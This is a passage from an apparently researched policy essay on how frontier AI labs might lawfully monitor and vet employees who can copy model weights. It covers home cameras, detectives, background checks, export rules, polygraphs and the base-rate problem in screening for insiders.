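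Enforcement is weak. Fines run from $100 to $500 per violation, and employees cannot sue under the law. The sponsor's original version of the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate Employer Surveillance to Protect Workers* (2025) would have let them sue, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

### Is watching a home office a job duty?

Suppose Leila has a job that lets her copy the model weights, and she moves to Portland, Maine, and works from a spare room. Her lab wants a camera on her desk during working hours. It writes into her contract that working on camera is one of a weights engineer's duties, and relies on the exception in subsection 3.

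The wording gives the lab an argument, because it refers to monitoring the employer requires. Gilligan and colleagues, who advise employers, think the exception should at least let companies insist on video during work calls. Verrill advises employers to amend job descriptions where the work can't be done safely without surveillance, which is nearly what Leila's lab has done.

The lab's reading is still poor. The camera is part of the work on a video call, where the job is to talk to people, but Leila's job is to run and repair training systems, and she could do all of it with the camera off. If listing supervision in a contract made it a duty, any employer could avoid the ban. The bill originally had no exception. Maine House Democrats' *Rep. Roeder's bill to protect workers enacted, awaiting governor's signature* shows that an amendment added one for monitoring needed "to fulfill the duties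 of their job". In *Testimony of Representative Amy Roeder Presenting LD 61* (2025), the sponsor's example of justified monitoring was cameras in company-owned tow trucks.

A lab would do better to rely on the definition of employer surveillance than on the exception. Subsection 3 bans home monitoring only "as a means of employer surveillance", and the definition excludes security cameras. The lab could argue that a camera meant to stop theft of model weights is a security camera, so neither the ban nor the notice rules apply. Roeder said that using surveillance technology for safety is "one thing" and that her target was productivity tracking, which helps the lab a little. But the same argument would let any shop put a camera in an employee's bedroom to deter theft, and Verrill's examples of exempt cameras are at loading docks and places where staff handle cash. A court would probably refuse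 to extend the exclusion to a private house, though the text doesn't rule this out. A lab that lost would owe at most $500 per violation.

Maine's earlier bill, *An Act to Protect Workers from Employer Surveillance* (2023), failed but proposed a better test. It would have allowed surveillance for data security only if it was strictly necessary, used the least invasive means, and covered as few employees as possible. It would also have banned audiovisual monitoring at home without exception.

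Leila's camera fails the 2023 test easily. The lab can block her home laptop from reaching the weights on its servers, and logs will show any attempt. The camera could catch her photographing the screen with her phone, which logs can't. But a screen shows perhaps 5,000 characters, so photographing one terabyte would take at least 200 million pictures. She could photograph a training method that fits into a few lines, but she could also remember it. The camera would also record her husband walking past, and give anyone who broke into the video system a view of her screen.

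In California, the new surveillance acts don't protect the home, so an employee would have to sue for intrusion upon seclusion or meet the test for a constitutional privacy claim in *Hill v. NCAA*. An all-day camera in her house would probably count as a serious invasion of privacy, unless the court decided that she had agreed to it.

### Chetu and the nine-hour webcam

A Dutch court has ruled on all-day webcam monitoring of a remote worker, though he had access to much less worth stealing than frontier lab employees do. He worked from home in the Netherlands as a telemarketer for Chetu, a Florida software company. Quartz's *A Dutch court says monitoring workers using webcams violates their human rights* reports that the company asked him three times to keep his webcam on. He replied that he didn't feel comfortable "being monitored for 9 hours a day by a camera". Chetu could already see his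 shared screen and follow what he did on his laptop. According to Fudzilla, a technology news site, the company argued that a camera was no different from being present in an office. It dismissed him in August 2022 for insubordination and refusal to work.

Dutch law allows instant dismissal for urgent reasons, such as stubborn refusal to follow reasonable orders. Buren (2023), a law firm, explains how the district court of Zeeland-West-Brabant applied this rule to a Chetu employee on 28 September 2022. His repeated objections could count as persistent refusal, but the order was not reasonable because it conflicted with his right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The dismissal was therefore invalid. Hearing (2022) put the cost to Chetu at €75,000.

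The judge applied the Convention to Chetu, a private company, by using it to decide what counts as a reasonable order. The Strasbourg court had asked national judges to do roughly this in *Bărbulescu*. The telemarketer got his judgment within weeks of losing his job.

The ruling is a weak precedent because the judge heard only one side. Chetu had already left the Netherlands and did not defend the case. No one argued that the camera protected anything valuable, which is what a lab would argue. Chetu's comparison of the filming with office supervision also deserved a proper answer, because a manager in an office walks past only now and then, the employee can see them coming, and none of it happens in the employee's home. Those differences remain when the purpose is security, so a lab would need evidence that the filming prevents theft.

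### *Ogletree* and the room scan

In February 2021, a Cleveland State University chemistry student named Ogletree was due to take an exam at home, in a bedroom of a house shared with a mother and two siblings. Two hours before the exam, the university told Ogletree that a supervisor would check the room. Ogletree objected that confidential tax documents were lying out and there was no time to put them away. When the exam began, the supervisor asked Ogletree to sweep the room with the webcam, and Ogletree complied. The sweep lasted less than a minute. Other students could see it, and an outside company kept the recording.

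In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the federal district court in northern Ohio held that the university's scan was an unreasonable search. The university relied on *Wyman v. James* (1971), in which the Supreme Court let New York stop welfare payments to a mother who refused a caseworker's home visit. Calabrese replied that *Wyman* concerned a limited condition that applied to every recipient, while Cleveland State left scans to the discretion of individual professors and supervisors.

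He then weighed the student's privacy, the nature of the intrusion, the university's interest and how well the method worked. He accepted that the scan was "minimally intrusive" and that preventing cheating was a legitimate aim. But the scan reached into a home at short notice, and a student with health problems had few other options during the pandemic. The university also had little evidence that scans worked, and students could cheat in ways that no scan would catch. A camera sweep of a lab employee's home office would have the same weakness, since a thief could bring out a second phone afterwards.

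Calabrese barred the university from scanning Ogletree's room unless it offered a reasonable alternative or got express consent, but the order applied only to Ogletree. The university's appeal closed in December 2023, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, and Benne, in *The Constitution and Online Exams*, reports that the decision was later vacated for procedural reasons. Other judges may still find its reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. Benne adds that courts assessing consent should consider the unequal power between teachers and students and whether the student knew they could refuse. Both considerations apply at least as strongly to employees.

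The Cleveland State ruling would not apply to most labs, because they are private. Above the Law (2022), a legal news site, noted that the Fourth Amendment applies to a state university but not to the privately run law school admission test. Pedrow and Cognato (2022) warned that private institutions might still face ordinary privacy claims over room scans. Under *Hill*, a scan of a few seconds, with notice, would probably not be serious enough for such a claim to succeed. Even a government employer might do better than Cleveland State did, because the Supreme Court has suggested that the realities of a workplace can lower the privacy employees may expect.

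The judge's remedy is still a good rule for a private company. An employee who doesn't want a room scan before a confidential call should be able to take the call at the office.

### Detectives and Credit Suisse

A company can also learn a lot about someone's home life by hiring a detective to watch their home. In September 2019 Iqbal Khan, a senior Credit Suisse banker who was leaving for its rival UBS, noticed private detectives following him in Zurich. Credit Suisse had feared that he would take colleagues with him, as AI labs now fear when their own staff leave. The bank at first presented the episode as an isolated case.

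*Credit Suisse observation activities* (2021), by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, reports that the bank planned seven observation operations between 2016 and 2019 and carried out most of them. Two targeted members of its executive board in Switzerland, and others targeted former employees and outsiders abroad. Managers usually decided on these operations informally and recorded neither clear reasons nor the risks. They used private messaging services, against the bank's policy, and in one case someone altered an invoice to hide the cost. The bank also gave the public and FINMA statements that were partly incomplete or wrong.

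Credit Suisse's policies neither banned observation nor regulated it, and a lab whose handbook doesn't mention detectives will be in the same position. FINMA reprimanded two people and opened proceedings against three more. It did not forbid future operations, but required the chief executive and the chair of the board to approve each one, so that someone is clearly responsible.

Requiring two approvals from senior management would be an improvement for most companies, but it gives little protection to someone who has fallen out with senior management. FINMA supervises banks, and it examined how the bank was run, not whether watching anyone's house was justified. A lab has no equivalent regulator that could demand its files, so it would also need someone outside the company to approve an operation.

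American law mostly permits watching people in public. General Motors had investigators follow its critic Ralph Nader in the 1960s, and in 1970 New York's highest court held that observing him in public was not in itself an invasion of privacy. Surveillance could become one if it was overzealous, for example if an investigator got close enough to see how much cash he withdrew at a bank. California forbids putting an electronic tracker on someone's car without the owner's consent. Within these limits, a lab could probably pay a licensed detective to note who visits Leila. It would need specific evidence about her to justify this, and it should take that evidence to the FBI, which can investigate with legal powers and under legal limits that a detective doesn't have.

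### Who may search a home

Police can search a home with a warrant if they persuade a judge that there is probable cause. The warrant must describe the place and the things they are looking for. They can also enter with consent or in an emergency. An employer has no such power. Even if a contract lets it "inspect home offices", it can't enter when the employee refuses, though the employee may lose the job.

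The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives companies one more route. A federal judge can order officers to seize property, without warning its owner, in order to stop a stolen secret from spreading. The act keeps this for extraordinary circumstances. Among other things, the company must show that:

- the person would evade an ordinary court order;
- the company faces immediate and irreparable harm;
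- it will probably be able to prove the theft;
- the person actually has the secret and the property;
- the person would destroy, move or hide them if warned.

Federal officers carry out the seizure, and the company's people may not take part. The court keeps what the officers take and holds a hearing within seven days. If the seizure is wrongful or excessive, the person can sue for damages. English courts can make a search order with similar conditions, and an independent solicitor supervises the search, so a London lab such as Google DeepMind has a comparable option.

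xAI got Li's devices through a temporary restraining order, without a seizure. If an employee has copied model weights to a drive at home and is about to leave the country, a seizure order or an urgent call to the FBI is the right tool. Either is slower than sending the security team round, but a judge has to agree first.

### Keeping the work out of the house

All of these problems shrink if nothing worth stealing reaches the home. The government already handles classified material this way. Only a few senior officials, who have specially built rooms, may take secret papers home, so the government doesn't film its analysts' home offices.

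A lab can do the same with weights and its most secret methods. Staff would handle them only in guarded rooms, where phones stay in lockers outside, the workstations have no internet connection, and cameras and door logs record who comes and goes. Staff could use their home laptops only for email, public code and published papers. The cameras would film people at work on the lab's premises, which is rung 1. Labs that aim for SL5 will probably need rooms like these anyway.

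Night-time breakdowns are hard to handle because a training run that fails at 3 a.m. wastes expensive computing time. The lab could deal with them without putting cameras in employees' homes. It could pay engineers to work night shifts on site, or let an engineer at home restart a job through a narrow interface that can't read or copy the weights, with a colleague approving each command.

The rooms reduce staff flexibility, and there is some evidence of how much workers value it. In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017), Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered applicants for American call-centre jobs different combinations of pay and conditions. On average, applicants would give up about 8 per cent of their wages for the option of working from home. If researchers felt the same, compensating forty people on $1 million a year each would cost $3.2 million a year, about 4 per cent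 of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Researchers might want far more, or hardly care. But with a sum this small, a lab that prefers cameras at home to save money should have to show its figures.

Losing staff may matter more than pay. Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang (2024) ran an experiment with 1,612 graduate employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company, some of whom could work from home two days a week. Resignations fell by a third in that group, with no measurable harm to performance. With rivals hiring, a lab that calls people back to the office should expect more resignations, at least among those with long commutes.

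Money also doesn't help a researcher who cares for a sick parent in another city, or whose visa keeps them abroad. The lab can open a second guarded site if it has several researchers in this position, or offer work that needs no access to the weights. American disability law may require it to look for an accommodation for a disabled employee, though not to let the weights out of the building. Some good candidates will still turn the job down.

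Neither a guarded room nor a camera on an employee's home desk can stop her from revealing secrets she remembers. To protect those secrets without telling fewer people, the lab would have to make it less likely that someone she meets could bribe or coerce her into revealing them.

The burden depends on how many people have to work onsite. A lab that classes every project as sensitive would end remote work for its whole staff, including Leila even if she only tested image generation. ISL5's onsite living quarters would make the home part of the facility, so they would not protect it at all.

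## Checking employees' contacts, money, travel and speech

A guarded room doesn't stop someone from offering to pay off Leila's debts in exchange for a training method she remembers. To notice such an offer early, a lab would want to know whom she meets, what she owes, where she travels and whether she has fallen out with the company. It can learn much of this without access to her phone or home, by buying a report on her, giving her a questionnaire, reading her posts or calling people who know her. Most of these checks belong on rungs 3 and 4 of the ladder of reach.

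An employee's outside contacts can matter to a lab's security. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reports that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to hire him for an AI startup in the kingdom. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The charges are unproven. A rule that staff must report approaches from foreign governments would have covered his contact with the royal, but a spy can leave things out of a report. The lab could see his searches without asking him, because they were on a company system.

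### The five levels of the SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains probably the most detailed public plan for vetting lab staff. It is a preliminary draft from Thiergart's task force, which includes security engineers from the labs. The plan assigns every job to one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL), based on how much access the job gives to the most capable models and the systems that protect them.

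| Level | What staff must accept | How the lab checks them |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement and notice of monitoring | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits; new screening every 18 months at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also giving notice of travel, and joint approval of critical operations | Also interviews with the employee and with references |
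| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Also special handling rules, and restrictions after leaving the company | Also intensive monitoring inside the restricted systems; new screening every 13 months |

Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire. The lab checks the answers against sources a company can lawfully use. The lab rescreens people if they move to a more sensitive job or if monitoring turns up something worrying, and can suspend their access in the meantime.

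Reporting duties sensibly increase with access. A receptionist doesn't have to list foreign friends, and only people at SenL-4 and above have to give notice of their travel. The form is harder to defend, because if the receptionist fills in anything like the full SF-86, the lab learns about her debts and relatives to protect secrets she never sees, which fails the test of necessity.

Screening also becomes only slightly more frequent as access increases. A contractor with a Top Secret clearance updates the questionnaire every five years, with automated checks in between. A lab would screen a SenL-1 employee at least three times over the same five years.

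A private company couldn't lawfully copy the whole SF-86, which has questions about arrests and some kinds of mental health treatment. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to ask about disabilities before making a job offer, and lets them ask existing staff only when the question is job-related and necessary for the business. California generally forbids employers to ask about arrests that did not lead to a conviction.

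Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but they doubt it is enough. The first open question they list is whether private vetting can ever suffice against the most capable nation-states. They suggest labs may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. They also don't yet know how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether the monitoring is feasible in US states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

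Others share this doubt. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that labs' risk reports summarise their background checks for high-risk roles, but says foreign agents are hard to catch even with world-class personnel security. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what AI security needs most. Vetting adapted to sensitive AI work was one of the priorities, but participants did not rate it among the ten most important.

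If private vetting can't reliably catch a trained agent, a lab can ask the government for help or rely less on vetting. Thiergart and colleagues do some of both, and they require two people to approve critical operations on the weights partly because private vetting is limited. That rule works even if the lab has misjudged who is disloyal, so it seems more useful than a longer questionnaire.

### Nationality or contacts

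A government rule that restricts access by nationality can end up cutting off everyone, as one did in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide, and its own foreign staff lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, recounts the episode and warns that the government could do the same to any lab's next model.

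The legal basis was the "deemed export" rule. Under US export regulations, someone who releases controlled technology to a foreign person in California has exported it to that person's country. (Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign persons.) Defence contractors and chip makers have long worked under this rule by writing technology control plans, which set out who may see what. Just Security recommends that labs do likewise, and that they vet people according to the harm their access could do:

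- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists, such as sanctions lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or test whether models help with weapons or hacking, would also go through a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries.
- The few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The lab would judge them by guidelines adapted from SEAD 4, the government's clearance criteria.

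The idea of substantive contacts comes from the arms-export regulations. Under them, nationality alone does not bar someone from defence technology. Instead, the regulations direct companies to look at regular travel to the countries concerned, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business ties and other conduct that suggests a risk. This is an improvement on the June order. A Chinese researcher who left China as a child and has no ties there would pass, while an American with a consulting contract from a Chinese state company would have to explain it.

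But "continuing contact with nationals" includes phoning one's mother. People born in a country have far more such contacts than other people do, so the review could exclude much the same people as a rule about birthplace. The arms regulations also presume that substantive contacts with certain countries, including China, create a risk. They were written mainly for foreign companies that receive American defence technology, where someone the company turns down may still have other work to do. A lab that borrows the test should drop the presumption and ask whether anyone could use the contact to put pressure on the employee.

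Just Security accepts that vetting will not settle every case. If a job involves controlled technology, a Chinese citizen may need an individual licence and cannot do that work until it is granted. The arms rules are stricter, with a policy of refusing licences for Chinese citizens. Labs may therefore have to exclude some people from tests meant to draw weapons information from a model, even if nobody doubts their loyalty.

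### What labs disclose, and the government's offer

The vetting that labs describe publicly is modest. Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers staff and applicants in the United States, lists three checks before a formal offer: references, searches of lists of sanctioned and politically exposed people, and basic criminal records where the role justifies them. After hiring, the company may monitor everything on its systems, as far as the law permits. It collects financial information such as salary and bank details to run the payroll. The policy does not mention credit checks, reports of foreign contacts or approval of private travel.

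Anthropic's *Applicant and Employee Privacy Notice (UK, EU and CH)* (2025) is more protective. The company records only whether someone passed or failed a criminal check, states its legal basis for each use of the data, and lets applicants respond to damaging findings where the law requires it. A hiring manager needs little more than a pass or fail, so American staff could have the same rule.

Both documents predate the labs' recruitment of investigators in 2026. According to Constantin, Anthropic has since told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting and insider-risk monitoring, but did not say what the vetting involves. Huxiu describes an OpenAI advertisement for a senior investigator who may draw evidence from access logs, interviews and open-source intelligence (publicly available information). Staff can't tell from this wording whether that means leaked files on public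 websites or employees' holiday photos.

Federal agencies may offer to help labs vet their employees. In early June 2026, a week before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memo tells the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies, and that they could offer help with personnel vetting.

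The 120 days ran out in early October, and there is little public record of what followed. At the end of November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still urging Washington to treat the labs' security as a national responsibility, not a private business decision. On 8 December, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency was working with the companies. Cooperation against foreign spies doesn't have to include vetting anyone, so it is unclear whether the offer has changed how any lab checks its staff.

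Labs may also hesitate to accept. Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market filing that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", according to Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. The government approved 219 H-1B skilled-worker visa beneficiaries for the company between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. A company that fears such action has good reason not to give the same government a list of staff whose parents live in China.

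### Buying a report on someone

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers background reports that an employer buys from an outside firm. The employer must tell the person about the report in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting or dismissing them because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights so that they can correct mistakes. The act also bars firms from reporting most old lawsuits and debts, but that limit doesn't apply to jobs paying $75,000 or more, which include practically every research job at a frontier lab.

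Federal agencies can withhold the advance copy in a national security investigation if the agency's head certifies in writing that giving it would cause serious harm. Private companies have no such exemption, even if they hold secrets that foreign governments want.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) goes further in regulating reports that employers buy on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must name the firm preparing the report, describe the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy. Someone who sues individually over a violation can recover their actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater. In *Connor v. First Student* (2018), a case about background checks on school bus drivers, the Supreme Court of California held that employers must comply with ICRAA even when a state credit reporting law covers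 the same check.

Security specialists object to giving candidates a copy. Just Security quotes Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, who told a Senate committee that candidates should not receive their counterintelligence assessments. He has a point, since a spy who reads the file learns what the company knows. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the procedural parts of ICRAA for defined sensitive jobs.

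ICRAA is a smaller obstacle than this suggests, because its rules on notice and permission don't apply when the employer suspects the person of wrongdoing. They also don't cover interviews by the lab's own investigators, although staff can usually get copies of any court records the lab finds. The law mostly protects employees who aren't under suspicion, and they gain the most from seeing a report based on mistaken identity.

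Sending only a recommendation would be worse for staff than either law, because a researcher might lose access to her work on an agency's advice, and neither she nor her manager would know why. The Supreme Court condemned a similar practice in *Greene v. McElroy*, and cleared contractors now get a written statement of reasons. If the government starts vetting lab staff, it should give them at least the same explanation.

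Section 1024.5 of the California Labor Code forbids employers to use credit reports except for certain jobs, including those of managers and people with access to trade secrets. A lab can therefore check the credit of a researcher who knows an unpublished training method, but usually not that of an office assistant. Federal bankruptcy law also forbids private employers to dismiss someone solely for having gone bankrupt.

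### Birthplace, passports and relatives

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, meaning where someone or their ancestors come from. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that this does not cover citizenship, so a Texas clothing factory could refuse to hire a Mexican citizen because she was not a US citizen. But an employer can't use a citizenship rule as a pretext for rejecting people of Mexican origin.

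A 1986 immigration law forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship in hiring or firing, but it protects only US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. It does not cover researchers on work visas. They may have a claim under an 1866 civil rights law, though courts have disagreed about how far it protects non-citizens from private employers.

National security is a defence only when the government sets the requirement. Title VII lets an employer turn away someone who fails a security requirement that the government has imposed under a statute or executive order. The 1986 law allows citizenship rules that a law, regulation or government contract requires. Anthropic could cite a government order when it cut off its foreign staff in June, but a lab that had kept foreign staff out on its own initiative in July would have had no order to cite.

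Checks meant to comply with export law can still be discriminatory. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had demanded foreign passports from permanent residents as part of its export-control process. A lab would do better to keep its export checks separate from hiring, and to ask everyone in a given role the same questions about foreign contacts. Asking only people with Chinese names would be strong evidence of discrimination.

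### Politics and private conduct

Most American employers can dismiss someone for what they do on a Saturday. A few states restrict this, in quite different ways.

California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities or threaten to fire them over those activities. In 1979 the state's highest court read "political activity" to include espousing a cause, so the law covers more than party politics. Another section of the Labor Code lets the state's Labor Commissioner pursue claims for wages that employees lost because they were punished for lawful conduct outside work. In *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance* (2003), a sales manager who had lost his job over a relationship with a subordinate relied on this section, but an appeals court held that it created no new rights.

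New York protects legal recreation and political activity outside working hours, but defines political activity as running for office, campaigning for a candidate or raising money for a candidate or party. An essay demanding slower AI development wouldn't count. The law also doesn't protect activity that creates a material conflict of interest related to the employer's trade secrets. In a 1995 case about two Walmart employees, a state appeals court ruled that dating was not recreation under the law.

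Colorado has the broadest rule, which bars employers from dismissing someone for lawful activity outside work unless restricting that activity relates to the job or prevents a conflict of interest. Courts have disagreed about whether this protects employees who criticise their employer. In *Marsh v. Delta Air Lines* (1997), a federal judge upheld the dismissal of a baggage handler who had criticised the airline in a letter to a newspaper, because staff owed the company some loyalty in public. In 2008 a state appeals court held that the law covered a worker who had complained to the federal workplace-safety agency in his own time.

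None of these laws stops a lab from reading public posts. They mostly restrict what the lab does afterwards, so an employee who is denied a promotion because of a post has to find out the reason before she can complain.

### Lie detectors

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers even to suggest a lie-detector test. An exception allows one during an investigation of a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to what went missing, and the employer must reasonably suspect the employee and explain why in writing beforehand. The employee can refuse the test or stop it at any time. The employer may not dismiss them for refusing or failing it without other evidence.

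A lab therefore can't screen all its weight custodians by polygraph. In California it would also have to tell a suspect in writing that the test is voluntary. The federal government is allowed to test contractors' staff in some intelligence work, so a lab's employees on classified contracts could face polygraphs that the lab itself isn't allowed to give.

### The notes at H&M

American law puts fewer limits on what a manager writes down after a friendly chat. European law covers those notes too, and the clothing company H&M was fined for keeping records of employees' private lives that managers had gathered partly in such chats.

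Since at least 2014, managers at its service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on the private lives of several hundred employees. After a holiday or sick leave, a team leader held a "welcome back talk" and often recorded what the person had done on holiday, or their symptoms and diagnosis. Managers also picked up details about family problems and religious beliefs in corridor conversations. Up to 50 managers could read the notes, and they used them in decisions about people's jobs. Staff learned of the files in October 2019, when a configuration error made them visible to the whole company for a few hours.

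In October 2020 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined H&M €35.3 million for violating the GDPR. The company apologised and paid compensation to the staff.

H&M's managers learned most of the information from employees themselves, in ordinary conversations about things like holidays. A lab that trains managers to pass on signs of stress or money trouble could build the same kind of file for security. Some of the information would also come under the GDPR's stricter rules for data on health, religion and political opinions. The lab would have better reasons than H&M, but it would still have to show why it needed each note, who could read it and when it would delete it.

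### Leila's mother, loan and blog

Suppose Leila works at an AI lab in California and is one of the forty people who can copy its model weights. Her mother and brother live in a country whose intelligence service targets AI companies. Leila has just borrowed $150,000 because her husband's restaurant failed. She also argues on a blog under her own name that her employer releases models too quickly.

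The lab may ask all forty custodians whether a close relative lives in a country that targets AI companies, and whether anyone has approached or threatened them. It should record that Leila has a parent there, but not her mother's name, politics or friends. It may ask Leila to let it know before she visits, so that it can lend her a clean phone and tell her whom to call if someone approaches her.

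If someone threatens Leila's mother, the lab should act at once by bringing in the FBI and offering help. It should not take away Leila's access to the weights just because she has a mother who could be threatened. If it did, she could claim national-origin discrimination, and the lab could not cite a government requirement in its defense. A coerced person may stay silent even when questioned, so requiring a second person to approve anything Leila does with the weights is a better safeguard.

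**Her loan.** Leila has access to trade secrets, so the lab may buy a credit report on her if it gives her notice and gets her permission. Asking her whether she has any debt she can't keep up with would be enough. The government's threshold for clearance holders, 120 days overdue, is a reasonable model. If she is paying on time, the lab doesn't need to record anything. If she isn't, it can note that she told it, offer a salary advance or financial advice, and delete the note when she has caught up.

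A bribe could pay off the debt, so a sudden repayment might be a stronger warning sign than the loan itself. But lab employees often hold valuable shares, and a large sale can also pay off a $150,000 debt at once. The lab can check its own records of share sales before asking the employee anything.

**Her blog.** The lab may read her blog because it is public, and may act if she publishes a secret. It can require staff to let someone check technical posts for confidential details, as long as the reviewer may not object to opinions. It should not ask about her politics or the private accounts where she discusses them. California law probably protects her campaigning for slower AI development, and federal labour law may protect posts that raise concerns about working conditions on her colleagues' behalf. The lab should keep her opinions out of security files, because if it collects critical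 posts, its staff will assume it uses them.

Each of these facts is ordinary, but an analyst who saw them together might call Leila a textbook target because she has family within reach, is short of money and is unhappy with her employer. That description could be correct without showing whether she would betray anyone. The analyst could offer her help, or look more closely at her activity on the servers that hold the weights, where the lab already monitors all forty custodians. The lab should need a reason based on something she has done before it goes further, for example by suspending her access. It should have to write down that reason and show it to her, and the reason should be sufficient without any mention of her mother or her blog.

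## Whether watching private lives finds insiders

Leila has family abroad, a loan and a critical blog, so she fits a security analyst's profile of someone a foreign service would recruit. The profile is useful to a lab only if people who fit it steal much more often than their colleagues do. If they don't, looking into employees' private lives fails the test of necessity, however much damage a theft would cause.

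### Four insiders among 4,000 staff

The main obstacle is the base rate, the share of staff who are harmful insiders. Suppose four of a lab's 4,000 staff are harmful insiders. The lab screens everyone's finances, travel and contacts with a method that catches 80 per cent of insiders and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest staff.

1. Of the four insiders, the screen flags about three.
2. Of the 3,996 honest staff, it flags about 80.
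3. The lab ends up with about 83 flags, of which about three are right.

About 25 of every 26 people the screen flags are honest. A flagged employee is almost forty times as likely to be an insider as a colleague picked at random, but that colleague's chance is only one in a thousand, so the flagged employee's is still under 4 per cent.

Repeating the screen doesn't fix this. If it wrongly flagged different people each quarter, it would flag about 310 honest staff within a year. More probably it would keep flagging the same 80, because the circumstances behind the flags, such as Leila's brother living abroad, would mostly stay the same.

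Defenders of screening can reply that a flag is only a reason to look more closely. Suppose investigators examine all 83 people with a second check that is just as accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's. They would be left with a useful shortlist of about four suspects, two or three of them insiders. But the lab would have investigated 80 honest people and, in part, their families, and still missed one or two of the four insiders. The second check would also probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes, because an investigator who looks into Leila will find the same brother and the same loan.

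The figure of four insiders is an assumption, and nobody knows the real number at any lab. If 40 of the 4,000 were insiders, 32 of about 111 flags would be correct, and screening would look much better. A company that several intelligence services are targeting could well have a higher rate of insiders than an ordinary employer.

Insiders are probably also more common among the people whom thieves most want to recruit. If one of the forty employees who can copy the weights is an insider, about half of the same screen's flags will be correct, and it will usually flag at most one honest person. If the forty are no more likely to be insiders than other employees, nearly every flag will be wrong, but there will be very few flags. Either way, screening forty people does less harm than screening 4,000. These estimates assume a screen that detects 80 per cent of insiders and wrongly flags 2 per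 cent of honest employees, and such a screen may not exist.

### The National Academies' ten spies

Lie detectors are one of the few screening methods with a serious body of research behind them. The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, asked the National Academies to review it. National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through a population of 10,000 employees that includes 10 spies. It assumes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The examiners can set the threshold for failing in two ways:

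| Threshold | Spies who fail | Honest employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to spare honest employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the strict threshold, about 200 honest people fail for every spy. The lenient threshold fails fewer honest people, but it also misses more spies, and eight of the ten keep their access.

These figures are generous to the polygraph. An appendix from the National Academies Press concludes that if spies make up one in 1,000 people or fewer, the test would wrongly flag at least hundreds of honest people for each spy caught, even on optimistic estimates of its accuracy. Spies who learn to beat the test would make the results worse. The invented screen at the 4,000-person lab catches 80 per cent of insiders, as the strict polygraph does, but wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest staff rather than 16 per cent.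 A lab that proposes a questionnaire or a contact review would have to explain why it expects to wrongly flag only an eighth as many honest staff as the polygraph.

Screening is also harder than investigating a known theft. An examiner who knows that a particular file is missing can ask about that file. The National Research Council points out that screening questions have to be generic, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and that the examiner and the person being questioned may both be unsure what counts as a truthful answer. Asking employees whether they have any "concerning" foreign contacts has the same problem.

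The polygraph's defenders say people confess during the test, or avoid spying because they fear it. Both effects may be real, but they depend on people believing in the machine and don't make its readings more accurate. According to *The Limits of the Polygraph*, in Issues in Science and Technology, advocates have repeatedly failed to build a strong scientific case for the test. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow inside the CIA, and Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the National Security Agency, both apparently passed polygraphs without difficulty.

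### What continuous vetting turns up

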